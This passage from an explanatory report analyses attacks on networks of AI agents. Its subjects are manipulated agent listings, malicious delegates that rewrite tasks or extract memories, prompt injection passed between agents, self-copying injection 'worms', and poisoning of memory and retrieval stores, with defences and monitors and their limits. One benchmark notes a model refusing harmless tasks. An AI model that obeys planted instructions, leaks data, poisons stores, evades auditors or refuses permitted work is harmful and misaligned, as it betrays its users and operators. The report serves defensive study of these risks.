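Longer lists of search results also led to worse purchases. When the number of results rose from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Many fake listings could therefore harm the shop even if its agent never hires one of them.

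By December 2026 all of these models were more than a year old. Newer models may resist the same tactics better, but they can have other weaknesses. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents bargain over coffee beans worth $4 each to the seller and $8 to the buyer. In 1,000 rounds without special tactics, neither side accepted a loss. The researchers then gave buyers strategies from a pool of about 30,000 that a model had generated from Wikipedia articles. One was to cite an invented treaty that capped the price of coffee. Faced with these strategies, some sellers accepted less than $4. The researchers suspect that safety training covers tricks that work on people but not those they would find absurd.

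A listing can also mislead through the identity it displays. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tested 16 agent systems, including some built on GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. In each task, an orchestrator could consult four subagents, one of which had a harmful goal. The researchers sometimes changed the label showing which model a subagent ran on, or whether it came from the same family as the orchestrator's model. Swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator got a response from the harmful subagent.

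When another subagent contradicted the harmful response, the orchestrator still acted on the harmful response in 72 per cent of cases on average. The researchers counted only 760 runs, out of 27,826, in which a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, so this figure covers a small part of the data. More broadly, even when the orchestrator had to consult all four subagents, a safer response determined the outcome in only 25 per cent of tasks, although one was available in 84 per cent. Of the three defences the researchers tried, hiding the identity labels helped most consistently. Before comparing listings, the shop's agent could likewise remove any claims about models and brands that it cannot verify.

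### Screening listings before the model reads them

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort the manipulation of agent cards into ten types, none of which a valid signature prevents. An attacker can influence selection with direct instructions, exaggerated claims, or text aimed at an automated checker. They can misrepresent an agent with false skills, skills unrelated to its stated purpose, or skills that are harmless alone but dangerous together. They can also use look-alike characters, padding, misleading web addresses or incomplete metadata to avoid detection.

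Two people reviewed the 310 live cards and labelled 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency analytics agent, and its description stated that the agent should be the top recommendation in its field. The researchers judged only the text of the cards and did not test whether any agent would follow it.

Their screening system, SecCard, checks the card's format, applies fixed rules, and then uses a separate language model with no tools or memory to judge the content. To test the model, the researchers inserted each of the ten manipulations into 60 benign live cards. The table compares the results with those on all 310 live cards. A false alarm is a benign card that the model flagged.

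| Judging model | Altered cards caught | False alarms, 60 originals | Suspicious or malicious live cards caught | False alarms, 282 benign live cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1.7% | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 5.0% | 96.4% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.3% | 6.7% | 100% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 5.0% | 96.4% | 14.9% |

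The results depend heavily on both the judge and the set of cards. The 60 originals were a random sample of the benign live cards, so each model's two false-alarm rates should be similar. For Claude Opus 4.8 they are 5.0 and 25.9 per cent, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. An operator would be wise to plan for the higher rate. If GPT-5.5 performed as it did on the live cards, it would wrongly flag about five of the example network's 100 honest agents and miss about three of the attacker's 25.

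These estimates assume an attacker who does not adapt, because the researchers did not rewrite the altered cards to get past the judge. Dai and colleagues deliberately made their descriptions sound natural, and the detectors in that study missed nearly all of them. The two studies used different detectors, so the results do not contradict each other. Exaggerated claims were also among the harder manipulations for several of SecCard's judges to detect. On a further set of 260 invented cards, detection of such claims ranged from 86 per cent with GPT-5.5 to 17 per cent with the weakest models. Screening is therefore more useful against crude instructions than against skilful advertising.

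### What one bad agent can do with a task

Even an honestly chosen agent can be malicious, and Laws and colleagues measured what such an agent can do once it has the task. They used AgentNet, an existing system for hop-by-hop delegation, with teams of four agents, and made one randomly chosen agent in each team malicious. The tasks came from HiddenBench, where each agent holds part of the information and none can solve the problem alone. After a training phase on 20 tasks, they ran each attack five times on 20 new tasks.

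They repeated the experiment with two language models, gpt-6.1-sol and the smaller open model Qwen3.8-27B. Without an attacker, gpt-6.1-sol answered 91 per cent of tasks correctly and Qwen 38 per cent. The table gives results for runs where the task reached the malicious agent. Failure rates cover only tasks that the same model had solved without an attacker. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and operators usually pay by the token.

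| What the malicious agent does | Measure | gpt-6.1-sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a false answer | Failed tasks | 100% | 100% |
| Tells an honest agent to return a false answer | Failed tasks | 86% | 91% |
| Passes on a false intermediate result | Failed tasks | 46% | 86% |
| Rewrites the user's task | Failed tasks | 100% | 100% |
| Alters the record of completed work | Failed tasks | 43% | 56% |
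| Always delegates to the least capable agent | Input tokens | 3.7× | 1.6× |
| Keeps sending the task out and calling it back | Input tokens | 3.5× | 2.3× |
| Pads the task with extra text | Input tokens | 7.7× | 1.5× |
| Declares itself the coordinator | Input tokens | 5.8× | 4.1× |
| Asks one agent for its memories | Leakage | 94% | 55% |
| Asks every agent for its memories | Leakage | 93% | 55% |
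| Asks an agent which model it runs on | Leakage | 66% | 52% |
| Asks an agent for its built-in instructions | Leakage | 1% | 33% |

The failure rate counts only runs in which the task reached the malicious agent, so a rate of 100 per cent does not mean that every task in the network failed. When the attack rewrote the task, 69 per cent of the relevant gpt-6.1-sol runs reached the malicious agent, so about 69 per cent of the relevant runs failed overall. The Qwen figure for the same attack covers only about 19 runs, because Qwen solved 38 of its 100 original runs and half of the corresponding attacked runs reached the malicious agent.

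The experiment also gives a rough check on the independence assumption. With gpt-6.1-sol, an undisturbed task took about three hops. If each hop had gone to one of the four agents independently and at random, 1 − 0.75³ = 58 per cent of runs would have reached the malicious one. The observed rates were higher, between 63 and 74 per cent, probably because each agent had information the others needed, so tasks tended to visit different agents. A task that visited three of the four agents would reach the malicious one 75 per cent of the time. The independent calculation may therefore underestimate the risk in networks of specialists.

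Rewriting the task works so well because every later agent works honestly on the wrong problem. In the shop's case, a malicious translator could pass the contract to the legal agent and ask it to check the formatting instead of the clauses. The legal agent would do as asked, and the useless result would be attributed to it.

Padding raised gpt-6.1-sol's input from about 24,000 tokens to about 188,000 but increased the running time by only 30 per cent. The honest agents that have to read the padding do most of the extra work. Qwen's input grew less because the researchers had to shorten the padding to fit the model's input limit. With gpt-6.1-sol, sending the task round in loops used fewer tokens than padding but more than doubled the running time.

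The 94 per cent leakage refers only to memories that the target agent had retrieved as relevant to the current task. It measures how closely the extracted text matched the originals, not how many copies were perfect. It is still serious, because a translator's most relevant memories when it receives a contract may be other customers' contracts. Qwen leaked less because it refused more often, but when it complied it revealed a similar number of memories. By contrast, gpt-6.1-sol almost never revealed its built-in instructions. The researchers attribute this to training against that particular request, which evidently did not extend to memories.

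### Signing every hand-over

Laws and colleagues attach a signed record to the task so that each agent can check the original task and the earlier steps. They call this record a verified execution trace.

1. The user writes an opening message with a task number, the task itself, a deadline and a list of agents allowed to work on it. The user signs this message and sends it to the first agent.
2. The agent does its part, then writes a message containing its result, the work that remains, the next agent's name, the time and the step number. It copies in the task number, deadline and list of allowed agents.
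3. The agent adds a hash of the previous message, signs its own message and attaches it to the trace.
4. The next agent checks the signatures and hashes, the names, the deadline and the order of the steps. It also checks that it has not already accepted the same step. If any check fails, it rejects the task.
5. The last agent returns the answer with the whole trace, which the user can forward to an auditor.
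6. The auditor repeats the cryptographic checks for the complete trace. If they succeed, it removes the signatures and gives a language model a summary of what each agent received, did, produced and passed on. The model then names the agent it considers malicious.

In symbols, the message at step *i* is

*m*ᵢ = (ID, *ts*ᵢ, *i*, *D*, *A*ᵢ, *A*ᵢ₊₁, *Q*c, *Q*r, *P*, *H*(*m*ᵢ₋₁)),

where *ts* is the time, *D* the deadline, *A*ᵢ and *A*ᵢ₊₁ the sender and recipient, *Q*c the completed work, *Q*r the remaining work, *P* the list of allowed agents, and *H* the hash function.

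A signature shows only who wrote a message, so the hash is needed to show which message it followed. If the translator warns that page three is illegible and a later agent deletes the warning from the trace, the next message's hash no longer matches, which reveals the change. To hide the deletion, the agent would have to forge a signature or find two messages with the same hash, both practically impossible with modern cryptography. The signatures and checks added negligible time compared with the model calls.

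Even with the trace, an agent can lie in a properly signed message, so the auditor also needs a language model. Laws and colleagues ran the auditor with gpt-6.1-sol on traces from all 13 attacks. Average recall, the share of cases in which the malicious agent was among those blamed, was 98 per cent. Average precision, which falls when the auditor also blames honest agents, was 83 per cent.

Most of the loss of precision came from four attacks that the cryptographic checks caught while the task was still running: rewriting the task, altering the record, padding, and self-appointment as coordinator. When a check fails, an outsider cannot tell whether the sender transmitted a bad message or the recipient is accusing it falsely, so the protocol blames both, which gives a precision of 50 per cent. For the other nine attacks, the model named a single agent. It found the culprit least often for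 false intermediate results, in 83 per cent of cases, because a false statement can look like an honest mistake.

The auditor's prompt also affected its accuracy. With a prompt from earlier work on accidental failures, recall averaged 64 per cent on seven of the attacks and was only 14 per cent for the theft of one agent's memories. A prompt that described an attacker's possible goals raised the average to 96 per cent.

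### Where the trace falls short

The new prompt also told the model that exactly one agent was malicious and that it had to name one even if none seemed obviously malicious. The researchers did not measure false alarms on clean runs, but under these instructions every clean run that reached the model would produce a false alarm. If an attacker interfered with five of the shop's 100 jobs and the shop audited all 100, the shop would accuse an honest agent about 95 times.

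Laws and colleagues intend users to call the auditor only when they suspect a problem, such as a wrong answer or an unusual delay. That suits attacks that rewrite a task beyond recognition, but memory theft gives the user little reason for suspicion. When the malicious agent asked every other agent for its memories, gpt-6.1-sol answered 90 per cent of tasks correctly, compared with 91 per cent normally, and took 30 per cent longer. The shop that hired a translator because it could not read Polish may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer.

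Collusion, which the study excludes, would weaken the trace. If an attacker controlled several consecutive identities, they could agree on a false account of their steps before signing it. They could also exploit the rule that blames both sides of a failed hand-over. The researchers expect the culprit to stand out over time because it will appear in more failures than honest agents. But an attacker with 25 identities could use each one for a single failure, while a busy honest agent that dealt with several of them would build up the worst record.

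The trace also does not check the binding of keys to agents, so it accepts all 25 of the attacker's identities. The list of allowed agents gives the user some control, but only if the user knows which agents to leave off, and it gives none if it includes the whole registry.

Attackers could also target the auditing model, because it reads text they wrote. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues include text aimed at automated checkers in their ten manipulations, but none of the 13 attacks by Laws and colleagues tried to influence the auditor. The recall of 98 per cent therefore applies only to attacks that do not try to influence the auditor.

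## Mapping how injected instructions pass between agents

An injected instruction can reach agents that never open the document containing it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) traces one through a system of three agents built on GPT-5.2. A user asked an orchestrator to summarise some job applications and send the summary to a colleague over Slack. The orchestrator could call on a database agent, which could read the applications, and a notification agent, which could send chat messages and emails. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' details to an outside email address.

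1. The database agent fetched the records, including the planted text, and returned them.
2. The orchestrator had a model summarise the records, and the instruction survived in the summary.
3. The orchestrator asked the notification agent to send the summary, and pasted the summary into the request.
4. The notification agent treated the whole message as its orders. It sent the chat message, then emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

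Each agent had a defence that stops text from a tool from changing its plan, and the defence worked for the first two agents. But the notification agent received the same text from the orchestrator, whose messages it treats as if they came from a user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes a trusted request when it passes from one agent to the next.

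Security engineers call a program in the notification agent's position a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone without that authority tricks the program into using it. Here, the attacker relied on the notification agent's ability to send email from the company's account, which the attacker did not have.

The furniture shop's agent, which has a payment wallet, could become a confused deputy too. Suppose the Polish contract contains an instruction for any agent that reads it to pay a registration fee. An honest translator would translate that instruction along with the rest, and the shop's agent might then pay the fee because the request arrived in work it had ordered.

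### Fourteen routes into one system

The planted text entered the first system through a tool's output (indirect injection) and reached the notification agent through a message (agent-to-agent injection). The sender of such a message can be hostile, or honest and copying what it read. Orchestrator-level injection targets the agent that divides up the work, and can change which agents receive tasks, how results are combined or when the job ends. In the example network, the shop's agent is the orchestrator for its own errands. Direct injection, which a user types in, matters less there because the shop's owner has no reason to attack the shop.

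In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured all four types on a system that analyses company filings. The system had an orchestrator and five specialist agents, for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and final output. The attacker controlled some of the content that the agents read, but none of the agents. An attack succeeded if an agent did something outside its permitted role.

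| Type | Route | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Overriding the orchestrator's instructions | 22% |
| Direct | Imitating the format of system text | 18% |
| Direct | Redefining the task midway | 16% |
| Indirect | Instructions in a retrieved document | 48% |
| Indirect | Instructions in an outside service's reply | 44% |
| Indirect | Instructions in new fields of a tool's output | 38% |
| Indirect | Instructions in a tool's description | 42% |
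| Agent-to-agent | Instructions in an agent's answer | 36% |
| Agent-to-agent | Long answers that crowd out the reader's own instructions | 28% |
| Agent-to-agent | Answers that imitate system messages | 34% |
| Agent-to-agent | Requests for help outside the intended chain | 26% |
| Orchestrator | Sending tasks to the wrong agent | 32% |
| Orchestrator | Corrupting the combined result | 28% |
| Orchestrator | Preventing the job from ending | 24% |

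Indirect injection through tools succeeded in 43 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 31.2 per cent overall. The researchers then added four defences, first one at a time and then together. The table gives the remaining success rate for each type of injection.

| Defence | Direct | Indirect | Agent-to-agent | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
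| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on everything entering or leaving an agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool permissions limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of who contacts whom | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report an overall rate of 4.2 per cent with all four defences, but the bottom row averages 3.2 per cent when weighted by the number of routes of each type. The difference is small. It is also odd that the checks on messages had no effect on agent-to-agent injection, since they covered every message between agents. The four agent-to-agent routes had 200 attack texts in total, and no whole number of successes out of 200 gives 1.2 per cent, so that figure must come from some other count.

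The samples were also small, with 50 attack texts for each route. The researchers tried them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest of the three rates, so the results describe the most vulnerable of three models from 2024. With 50 attempts, a rate of 48 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the order of the four indirect routes could easily be due to chance.

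When an attack text failed in early rounds, Paul and Nandy rewrote it to get past the agents' built-in instructions, the weakest defence, but not the four added defences. They acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might do better, and cite a review of 78 studies in which such attackers succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time against leading defences. The 4.2 per cent is best read as the success rate of an attacker who has never encountered these defences.

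### When an injection spreads

An injected instruction can also include a command to pass it on to other agents. An outbreak grows if each infected agent infects more than one new agent on average, and dies out if the average is below one. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number.

Suppose each agent in the example network sends messages to ten others. If every message from an infected agent had a 31.2 per cent chance of infecting its reader, the reproduction number would be 10 × 0.312 = 3.1. One infected agent would lead to about 3 new infections in the first round, 10 in the second and 30 in the third, by which point nearly half of the 100 honest agents would be infected. At 4.2 per cent, the reproduction number would be 10 × 0.042 = 0.42, and the outbreak would die out.

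An outbreak that dies out can still do damage. *When Small Acts Scale* (2025), a study of how behaviour spreads through networks, gives the total reach per starting point as 1/(1 − *r*) when the reproduction number *r* is below 1. For *r* = 0.42, this is 1.7 agents, including the first. If each of the attacker's 25 identities messaged ten honest agents, they would infect about 25 × 0.42/0.58 = 18 honest agents before the outbreak ended, ignoring overlaps. The attacker could then try again with new wording.

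This estimate uses Paul and Nandy's overall success rate as the chance of infection per contact, which they did not measure. Their rate counts any action outside an agent's role, over 14 routes, only four of which are messages between agents. To spread the attack, an agent must also copy the instruction into its own messages in a form that works on the next agent that reads them. If only one in four successful injections led to such a copy, the reproduction number without defences would be 0.78 and the outbreak would die out.

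The number of contacts matters as much as the infection rate. At an infection rate of 4.2 per cent, an agent with 24 or more contacts infects more than one other on average, and three agents in the Pilot Protocol study had over 25 connections each. But agents that share contacts waste some of their messages on the same readers. *Epidemic reproduction numbers in spatial networks* (2026) confirms that triangles of mutual contacts lower the reproduction number.

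The average success rate also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. A rate of 4.2 per cent might mean that every attack text works about one time in 24, or that one text in 24 works almost every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds the effective text could infect nearly all ten contacts of each infected agent. The second case is more likely when many agents run on the same model.

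### From the 2024 experiments to current models

The idea of self-copying prompts predates today's agent networks. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) traces it to Morris II, which demonstrated prompts that copy themselves through AI applications, and to *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), which extended it to groups of agents that talk to one another.

Lee and Tiwari tested chains of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, an injection that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent, while a self-copying one could travel the length of the chain. They also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that met for random conversations. When the injected prompt manipulated the score that decided which memories an agent recalled, it spread from one agent to all ten in the smallest town after an average of 4.7 rounds. Without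 this manipulation, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

GPT-4o followed an injected prompt more precisely than GPT-3.5 did, so Lee and Tiwari warned that stronger models are not inherently safer. Later models have given different results. Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo, a benchmark in which an orchestrator and two to four helpers handle office work, banking, chat or travel. They ran 949 attacked tasks per model, with and without CaMeL, the defence each agent had in the job-application example.

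| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0% | 0% |

A model can have a low rate without recognising the attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed most ordinary tasks, so it may also have failed at the attacker's task. Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in this benchmark, possibly because the setting resembled a security test. Neither explanation applies to GPT-5.5, and its result is a real improvement on GPT-4.1. But the attacks came from an existing collection, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that adaptive attackers in large tests have broken every frontier model tested.

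*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated an attack on AI assistants that belonged to different people and never contacted one another. The assistants only read and wrote documents that their owners exchanged. The researchers used an AI agent to refine an attack text for each target model, then froze the text and tested it on unfamiliar documents and goals. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack reached 60 to 80 per cent of the assistants in the larger simulations and travelled up to eight hops.

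An infected assistant kept a short instruction in its memory to send every document it wrote to a web service run by the attacker. The service inserted a fresh copy of the full attack text and returned the document, so the attack did not rely on assistants copying a long text accurately. When the researchers removed the service, the attack degraded with each hop, because assistants paraphrase and shorten what they pass on. A block on unapproved web addresses would therefore have stopped the stronger version.

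Simulations may exaggerate how far such attacks spread in practice. *AgentWorm* (2026), which tested self-spreading attacks on five models, notes that ordinary traffic in a real channel dilutes the attacker's message, and that some operators require approval for commands or restrict what an agent can write to disk.

### What researchers found on Moltbook

Agents on Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, read posts that anyone could write. For *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) collected 19,802 posts from the first three days and counted 506 injection attempts. Two later studies used larger samples and different definitions.

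For *When Agents Talk* (2026), 10a Labs used a language model to sort posts by potential harm, and a security specialist reviewed those the model marked as malicious. 10a Labs reports that 18.28 per cent of the content was harmful, but most of this was insults and manipulative rhetoric. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a student project, searched for keywords and included embedded advertising.

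| Study | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts | Instructions aimed at agents | 2.6% |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | Explicitly malicious posts, including scams and credential theft | 1.48% |
| Keane | 137,014 posts and comments | Keyword matches for seven kinds of injection | 10.07% |

The two lower figures are more useful for a threat model, because keyword searches pick up jokes and discussions of injection as well as attempts. By default, a Moltbook agent was told to check in every half hour and fetch the 15 newest posts. Even at the lower rates, between a fifth and a third of those checks would include at least one malicious post if such posts were spread evenly.

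Riegler and Gautam's main count found 506 injections, and the account that posted the most made 60 of them, about 12 per cent. A different account wrote 17 of the 28 comments containing commands for agents to run, or 61 per cent. Riegler says in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that people had instructed both accounts to behave this way. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) cites the figure of 506 but repeats a misreading of the results, that one actor was behind most of the injections.

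Keane's figures for how much individual agents contributed are less reliable. Keane reports that one agent made 27 per cent of the injections in a first sample of 47,735 items and 3.1 per cent in the full collection. But 3.1 per cent of the full total is about 430 injections, fewer than the 1,137 attributed to that agent in the first sample. Keane also gives the first sample's injection rate as 18.85 per cent, while the study's own counts give 8.8 per cent.

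The count of about 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million agents has a firmer basis. In the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser, the security company Wiz found a key that gave access to the site's entire database, including its list of owners. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, nothing stopped one person from registering millions of agents. Anyone with the key could also edit existing posts, so an attacker could have put instructions into a popular post by a trusted agent without having to influence that agent. Moltbook secured the database within hours of Wiz's report.

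None of these counts measures how many agents obeyed. The best evidence comes from a live test that the security company Zenity Labs describes in *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. The researchers first tested posts on their own agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and Claude models. The agents mostly ignored crude injections but responded to posts that told a story about agent technology and ended with a question. The researchers then published posts of this kind from several accounts, with a harmless link in each. In less than a week, the links had received visits from more than 1,000 separate internet addresses, and some agents had republished variations of the posts.

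Following a link is much less serious than sending money or passwords, and an agent browsing a forum may have its owner's permission to do it. So the test shows that posts can steer many agents, but not that they would have carried out a harmful request. It also suggests why a filter trained on crude injections would miss the more effective posts.

### Defences and their limits

Lee and Tiwari tagged every agent's output so that the next agent could tell that output from a user's request. The tag worked well in combination with other defences but was not enough alone. A model can ignore the tag, like any other text it reads.

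A cryptographic signature is harder to fake, but it only proves who sent a message and can't show whether the message is safe. In the job-application example, the orchestrator could have signed its request correctly and the applicants' details would still have leaked. Paul and Nandy attribute the fall in agent-to-agent injection to signatures that injected text cannot forge. But their threat model includes compromised agents that write harmful answers themselves, and these agents can sign with their own valid keys. All 25 of the attacker's identities in the example network can do the same, so the rate of 2.8 per cent is a poor guide to that network.

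**Separating planning from reading.** CaMeL divides an agent's work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take. The second reads untrusted text, for instance to summarise it, but cannot use tools. Software outside both models runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. As a result, planted text can distort the summary but cannot add steps to the program.

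The protection ends when one agent's data becomes part of another's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that protecting each agent in a hierarchy separately cannot protect the whole system if an agent can be asked to read untrusted content and then instruct another agent based on what it found. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction and sealed data. It blocks any instruction that depends on anything a tool returned, and it keeps the sealed data from the receiving agent's planner.

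No attack in the benchmark succeeded against multi-CaMeL, but the agents completed fewer tasks. In a separate test on industrial maintenance work, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two models. Untrusted data can still determine which of the planned steps an agent takes, or make the final answer wrong.

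Hop-by-hop delegation breaks multi-CaMeL's central rule, because each agent writes the next agent's instructions after reading text from outside. The shop could keep the rule by planning every step in advance, but a translator could then no longer decide that the contract needs a lawyer. The shop also can't check that a stranger's agent runs the software.

**Limiting permissions.** An agent that obeys an attacker can do only what its permissions allow. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the AI industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns of a "lethal trifecta" in which an agent can read private data, take in text from outsiders, and send messages or requests to other systems. One proposed rule is that no agent should have all three abilities.

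The shop's agent has all three as soon as it opens the contract, since the document is both private and written by an outsider. Splitting the job between agents does not necessarily help. In the job-application example, the database agent had the private data and the untrusted text, and the notification agent had the outside connection. An analyst has to apply the rule to every group of agents that exchange messages. Role limits also do not prevent misuse within a role. In Paul and Nandy's test, role limits blocked every observed attempt to use a forbidden tool, but indirect injection still succeeded 34 per cent of the time.

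**Restricting the format of messages** can leave an attacker almost nowhere to put an instruction, for example if the translator can return only a price, a date and a yes-or-no answer. This suits payments and bookings, but a translated contract has to be free text. The format itself also needs protection, because Paul and Nandy succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts by adding fields to a tool's output.

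A filter looks for text that resembles an instruction and removes it or stops the message. In small tests on older models, Qiao and colleagues told a filter to block a secret code, then got the code out in all five attempts by asking for a comma after each digit. Filters can also interrupt legitimate work, and Paul and Nandy's classifier wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of harmless inputs. At that rate, a job with 15 messages would have about a 30 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent.

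Paul and Nandy's monitor compared who contacted whom with the expected workflow, and caught 84 per cent of orchestrator-level attacks. This method requires someone who can see all the messages and knows what normal traffic looks like. It would be hard to use in the example network, where nobody can see the whole chain and agents routinely contact new agents.

Better training in putting the principal's instructions first probably explains much of the difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5. This is the only defence here that the shop can adopt just by choosing a recent model, but the shop cannot choose the models that other agents run on.

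Most of these results come from systems where one operator could install the same defence everywhere. The shop controls only its own agent, so its most dependable protection is to limit what that agent can do after it has been fooled. Software outside the model can restrict payments to accounts the owner has entered and block web addresses the owner has not approved. The owner can also confirm large payments in person, although the Frontier Model Forum warns that people who get too many such requests start approving them without reading. With these limits in place, the false registration fee in the Polish contract would fail even if the shop's agent tried to pay it. The limits would not stop the translator's agent from obeying the same line or sending the contract to someone else.

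## Finding where poisoned data enters and persists

The false registration fee in the Polish contract is dangerous only while the shop's agent is working on that contract. Poisoned data stays in a data store or a trained model and causes damage in a later job, often one done by an agent the attacker never contacted. Prompt injection is one way to deliver it, but the poison can also be a plain falsehood, such as the remark that a one-sided penalty clause is standard in Polish contracts.

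*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that claims the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to an outside address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the preference may forward every later invoice too.

These delayed effects went largely unmeasured until recently. In a survey of work up to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark for attacks that act across sessions. Several teams have since published tests.

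### Five places where poison can stay

The most obvious place for poisoned data to enter and persist is an agent's own memory. It can also enter through a shared retrieval store, a collection of documents and notes that several agents can search and add to, or through the tools and skills that agents install from registries. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, for one type of work. User feedback can poison a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and so can data from organisations that train a model together.

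| Place | Who can write | Who reads | How long poison lasts | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's memory | The agent, based on anything it has read | The same agent | Until someone deletes it or the software overwrites it | Delete the entry and every note based on it |
| Shared retrieval store | Every agent with write access | Every agent that searches the store | As long as the entry stays | The host deletes it, and readers clean their own memories |
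| Tool or skill registry | Any publisher that meets the entry rules | Every agent that installs the item | Every session after installation | The registry delists it, and each user uninstalls it and replaces exposed passwords |
| Feedback used for training | Anyone who can post a rating | Every user of the trained model | Until someone retrains the model | Discard the ratings and retrain |
| Jointly trained model | Every participant | Every participant | Until someone retrains the model | Return to an earlier version and retrain without the attacker |

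In the first three places, an operator can identify the false item. But training spreads the effect of a false rating across many weights, so deleting the rating afterwards does not change the model.

### From a stored entry to a changed decision

Ge defines retrieval poisoning for a knowledge base *K* that several agents share. When agent *i* has a query *q*, the search returns the entries Retrieve(*K*, *q*), and the agent makes the decision *d*ᵢ(*q*, Retrieve(*K*, *q*)). The attacker adds one entry, *k*\*, aimed at a target query *q*\*. The attack needs the search to return the new entry,

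*k*\* ∈ Retrieve(*K* ∪ {*k*\*}, *q*\*),

and the entry to corrupt the agent's output. Put as a formula, that second condition includes

*d*ᵢ(*q*\*, Retrieve(*K* ∪ {*k*\*}, *q*\*)) ≠ *d*ᵢ(*q*\*, Retrieve(*K*, *q*\*)).

A false entry does harm only if a search returns it and it changes the agent's decision. A useful new entry is also meant to be found and to change decisions, so a filter has to judge whether the change is for the worse. That usually requires knowing the right answer.

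To poison an agent's private memory, an attacker must first get the agent to save the false entry. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole attack on six models, using ordinary documents with hidden text that told the assistant to remember something false about its user. When assistants managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 per cent of the false preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2 per cent. They saved 91.5 and 6.5 per cent, respectively, of false memories about actions, such as where to upload files.

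The researchers then planted memories directly and opened new sessions. The memory manager retrieved the false entry at least 90 per cent of the time when the new request was on a related topic, compared with 3 to 18 per cent when it was unrelated. When an agent retrieved a false entry for a related task, the entry affected its actions 60 to 89 per cent of the time. The full attack, from planted document to harmful action, succeeded in 3 to 66 per cent of related tasks, depending on the model. These results suggest that an attacker is more likely to influence contract reviews by planting a false memory about contracts than one about an unrelated topic.

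The memory software matters as well as the model. Yang and colleagues put a single poisoned tool result into an agent's first task and tracked it through the rest of a series of up to 35 tasks. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. The table gives results for attack text that another model had refined against each system.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved poison | Later tasks that carried out the attack | Poisoned retrievals that included a later copy |
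|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93% | 44% | 63% |
| Memora | 93% | 30% | 52% |
| Letta | 72% | 46% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 72% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 31% | 9% | 37% |

Graphiti saved the poisoned text in every run but retrieved it least often. Its search returns short facts about how things are related, and in one run the researchers inspected, those facts did not include the poisoned text.

A fuller memory also gave some protection. In a harder test with four kinds of work and about 50 earlier conversations already in memory, no system carried out the attack in more than 5.3 per cent of later tasks. But 45 per cent of runs with Memora included at least one successful attack. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) makes the related criticism that an earlier attack was tested under largely idealised conditions. That attack's reported success rate for planting false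 records through ordinary queries alone was more than 95 per cent.

### How one false entry becomes several

Ge points out that a misled agent may write further false entries that mislead it or other agents again. For the shop, the loop could run as follows.

1. The hostile legal agent reports that the penalty clause is standard, and the shop's agent saves the remark.
2. For the next Polish contract, the shop's agent retrieves the remark, does not flag the clause, and saves a note that it reviewed the contract and found the clause normal.
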